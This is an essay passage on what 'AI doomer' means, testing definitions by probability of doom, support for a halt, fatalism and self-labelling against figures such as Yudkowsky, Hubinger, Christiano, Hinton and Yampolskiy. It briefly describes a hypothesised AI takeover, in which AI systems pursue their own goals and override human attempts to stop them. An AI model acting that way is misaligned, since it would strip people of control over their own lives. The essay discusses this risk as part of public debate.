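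One commenter gave the most precise definition, using "doomer" for people who hold three beliefs: P(doom) is high, AI will have little effect on the world before it becomes very dangerous, and powerful AI systems will be highly rational agents. The commenter suggested replacing the word with "MIRI-style pessimist". Others liked this term because it wasn't insulting and allowed for other kinds of pessimists.

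Bloom preferred a full description, such as "people who assign 80% or more to doom", and suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" as shorter alternatives. But "AI pessimist" would also describe Timnit Gebru, who thinks AI does great harm and is scathing about predictions of doom. "Optimist" is no clearer, since it could describe someone who expects a treaty to prevent superintelligence or someone who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Nevin Freeman also looked for an alternative to "doomer" and settled on "AI prepper", which has not caught on either.

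"MIRI-style pessimist" is the best of these names because a listener can tell from it which arguments the person accepts. It would also exclude most of the people whom journalists call doomers.

### How likely does doom have to be?

Many definitions depend on how likely someone thinks doom is. In the weakest sense, a doomer thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. That includes everyone who sincerely signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In a stronger sense, a doomer thinks extinction is probable but still worth fighting, as Yudkowsky does. In the strongest sense, a doomer thinks extinction is inevitable and that there is no point in trying to stop it. People often use the word this way about climate change but rarely about AI, so those who know it from climate debates may wrongly assume that an "AI doomer"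 has given up.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed avoiding the word and dividing people into four bands:

| P(doom) | Bensinger's name |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | AGI risk fractionalist |
| 2% to 20% | AGI-wary |
| 20% to 80% | AGI-alarmed |
| Over 80% | AGI-grim |

The two middle bands take similar amounts of evidence to cross. By Bayes' rule, moving from 2% to 20% takes evidence about 12 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, and moving from 20% to 80% takes evidence 16 times as likely. But any cutoff separates people who nearly agree. Someone who went from 19% to 21% would change labels, while the person who went from 3.38% to 17.42% was "AGI-wary" throughout.

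The label does little harm if it only describes someone's estimate of the risk from AI, but it matters more if people draw conclusions about policy from it. *Varieties of Doom* describes a convention that anyone who puts the risk above 10% is a doomer, on the theory that a risk that high settles what they should do about AI. Its writer, who had sometimes given 12% in private, rejects both the label and the inference. The essay argues that someone in 1900 could have seen a 20% chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect and still have reasonably opposed a ban on machines that emit carbon dioxide.

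The comparison with global warming shows that a probability alone doesn't determine a policy. It is less helpful for deciding whether to ban superintelligence, because warming happens slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and many people who want a ban don't expect to get that chance with AI.

### Wanting a halt, giving up and accepting the name

Another test is whether someone wants to halt the development of advanced AI. This predicts their actions better than their P(doom) does, because people with the same P(doom) can disagree about whether to halt development.

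*Varieties of Doom* compares two choices. During a 30-year pause, there is a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization. If people build advanced AI instead, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone and goes on to create a future 70% as valuable as the one humans would have had. If a good human future is worth 1, the expected losses are roughly

pause: 0.15 × 1 = 0.15

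building AI: 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.03.

On these figures, building AI is much better than pausing. It would be better even if the machines' future were worthless, since the loss would rise only to 0.10. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the risk of war, which the essay counts only against the pause, although countries could also go to war while racing to build AI.

A campaigner might also have a P(doom) of 10% but think war is equally likely with or without a halt. If she believes a halt would cut the risk from AI to 5%, she should want one unless its other effects would reduce the value of the future by more than 5%. She doesn't have to agree with Yudkowsky about takeoff, training or much else.

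Fatalism is almost the opposite test. Campaigning for a halt makes sense only if it might work, so the people who do most to spread the fear of extinction are unlikely to be fatalists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary in September by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and told readers that "we need all hands on deck". MIRI's staff also list, among the key points of MIRI's case for expecting extinction, that a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert it.

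The last test is whether people accept the label. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom, calls himself a doomer but gives roughly a 50% chance that AI will kill all of humanity within our lifetimes, so he would fail the 80% test. Jacob Coxon rejected the word when headline writers applied it to him. This test is polite, but it would leave very few doomers, because people mostly use the word for others. Bloom mentioned that Raymond Arnold, who organized the 2025 Solstice, had recently used it, but using it for a set of views doesn't mean he calls himself a doomer.

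### Seven cases

The table applies these tests to six real people and the imaginary campaigner. Their figures are not directly comparable because Hubinger's is for human extinction within ten years, Christiano's is for an AI takeover within one year, and Yampolskiy's covers the next century. "Unclear" means the person's best-known statements don't settle the question.

| Test | Yudkowsky | Hubinger | Christiano | Arnold | Hinton | Yampolskiy | Campaigner |
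|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent figure | Over 95% | Over 10% | About 10% | Over 50% | 10–20% | 99.9% or more | 10% |
| Bensinger's band | Grim | Wary or higher | Wary | Alarmed or grim | Wary | Grim | Wary |
| Worried, at 5% or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks doom probable | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| At 80% or more | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
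| In MIRI's circle | Yes | Former staff | Former collaborator | Loosely | No | Former adviser | No |
| Holds all three MIRI-style beliefs | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Wants a halt | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Yes, to superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Fatalist | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Accepts the label | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |

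Everyone in the table passes the test of serious worry but fails the test of fatalism. The other tests select different people. For example, the campaigner wants a halt, as Yudkowsky does, but has a far lower estimate of the risk and no connection to MIRI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, comes closest to thinking doom inevitable. His published estimates of its probability range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. Bensinger's scheme puts both figures in the same band, although the odds of doom are about 100,000 times higher at the second. But he is not a fatalist either. He argues that people should not build a superintelligence because nobody could control it indefinitely.

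Arnold sounded most like a fatalist at the 2025 Solstice, but an estimate above 50% still allows a chance of survival, and he designed the evening to end in defiance.

Geoffrey Hinton's classification depends on which of his estimates you use. Axios gives his estimate of extinction as 10% to 20%. MIRI's staff quote him suggesting 10% over the next 20 years, and saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. The figure above 50% is his own impression, and the lower range allows for the opinions of others. He is therefore "AGI-wary" by the lower range and at least "AGI-alarmed" by his own impression. In October 2025 he also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That puts him closer to Yudkowsky on policy than his estimates would suggest.

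#### Hubinger

Evan Hubinger is the hardest to classify. Bloom's post names him, along with Yudkowsky and Soares, as an example of a doomer in the sense of MIRI's circle. But he now leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the companies that Yudkowsky wants governments to stop. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that when he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, he described the risk from existing models as "low" and worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

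His P(doom) could still be high, because "more than 10%" has no upper limit and excludes both extinction after 2036 and a takeover that people survive. He might pass the 80% test if asked about all permanent disasters over the next century. But nobody can infer this from his history at MIRI, because researchers there disagree about how likely disaster is.

Whether Hubinger's statement sounds like doom also depends on the audience. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of disaster. Hubinger's number can reasonably seem modest to someone comparing it with Yudkowsky's and shocking to someone who has never heard such estimates.

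Working at Anthropic doesn't show whether someone is a doomer. If the term means a person who wants every AI company to halt development, the job is evidence against the label but not proof, since an employee can favor a halt that applies to everyone. If it means anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, the person may have taken the job because of that fear.

#### Christiano

Paul Christiano's case shows how much the label depends on who uses it. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios reported the appointment under the headline *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), while Ammon News used *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). On LessWrong, some readers remembered Christiano as the main counterweight to Yudkowsky's pessimism.

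Christiano's estimates help explain the confusion. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year and 15% over the next three. By mid-November he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him giving "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome, in which misaligned AI prevents people from going about their lives within a year, even if only through collateral damage. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a higher figure that applies only if companies take no proactive steps.

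A reporter could therefore have quoted Christiano at 4%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 50% within about ten weeks. The figures differ mostly because they cover different outcomes and periods and rest on different assumptions, but he had also become more worried. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

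Even an AI takeover is not the same as extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover from a lecture in Toronto: AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he also told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

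By a rough calculation, Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates are surprisingly close. If one takeover in four leads to extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, Christiano's 15% chance of takeover over three years implies about a 4% chance of extinction in that time. Hubinger's 10%, if spread evenly over ten years, implies about 3% in the first three. The two may not agree, since Christiano might not accept Greenblatt's guess and Hubinger's figure is a minimum. Still, the comparison shows that a person's reputation as a pessimist or an optimist can be a poor guide to their estimates.

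Christiano wants a limited pause. Constantin reports that he thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft. He expects this to take at least months, possibly six to 12. Otherwise, he argues, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that would race ahead. Such a pause would not satisfy someone who wants a permanent ban, but it goes beyond what any leading company has agreed to do.

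Wilkins asks why anyone with such fears would sit on OpenAI's board rather than spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano answers in his statement that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He may be wrong, but someone can fear what a company builds and still join it to change it. A test that counted only people who refused to work with AI companies would exclude those who share the fear but have a different strategy for reducing the risk.

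### A cluster, a camp or a subculture?

"Doomers" could be a real group in several ways. They could be a statistical cluster, meaning people whose beliefs tend to go together. They could be a political camp that works for a shared goal, or a subculture with its own customs and sense of belonging. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

To test whether these beliefs cluster, researchers would have to ask the same people about P(doom), takeoff and how AI systems will pursue goals. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 200 have a high P(doom), 300 expect a fast takeoff and 400 expect AI systems to be highly rational agents. If these beliefs were unrelated, about 24 people would hold all three, so a count of 150 would clearly show a connection.

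A correlation among the three beliefs would still not show that doomers are a separate kind of person. Tall people tend to have large feet, but humanity doesn't divide into a tall, large-footed group and a short, small-footed one. Researchers would also need to find that many people hold all three beliefs or none, and that few hold only one or two.

The closest existing evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts. Field complains that online debate has turned to name-calling with words such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Field's division between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent is a real pattern of belief, but "doomer" would be a misleading name for the second group because seeing AI as an agent doesn't determine a person's P(doom).

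*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* describes doomers more narrowly, as people who think a misaligned superintelligence could appear suddenly, often put P(doom) above 95%, and want to stop all research that might produce one until people solve alignment. It names Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, as examples. But it also mentions people who are doomers mainly because they expect AGI very soon. If people can reach the same conclusion for such different reasons, a survey might find several small clusters of doomers instead of one.

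A political camp is easier to detect, because its members sign the same statements, fund the same organizations and support the same bills. There is good evidence of a camp that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, which includes MIRI, PauseAI and Bernie Sanders. The imaginary campaigner would also fit in. However, a high P(doom) is neither necessary nor sufficient for membership.

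Reactions to Christiano's appointment show that people who fear AI are divided. In the LessWrong discussion of his statement, one researcher said he had resigned from Constellation because AI companies had "captured" AI safety and Christiano's approach had too much influence there. Another commenter thought any technical job at OpenAI was unethical but considered the board seat defensible. A third complained that Yudkowsky and others had started to blame "the EAs", or effective altruists, as if they were a hostile tribe. All of these people could be doomers in the weakest sense, yet they disagree about whom to work with. Showing that they form one camp would require evidence that they act together on more than a general statement of concern.

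Showing that doomers are a subculture would require evidence about how they live and whom they recognize as fellow members. The comparison of pessimists and optimists in the same city would help, as would a simpler study in which researchers gave members of the community a list of well-known names and asked which were doomers. If the people on the list mostly agreed with everyone else about who belonged, and included themselves, that would suggest a group whose members recognize its boundary. Bloom's few guests could not agree on what the word meant, which is some early evidence against this. Shapira is comfortable being called a doomer, but a subculture would need many people like him who also had customs that other rationalists didn't share.
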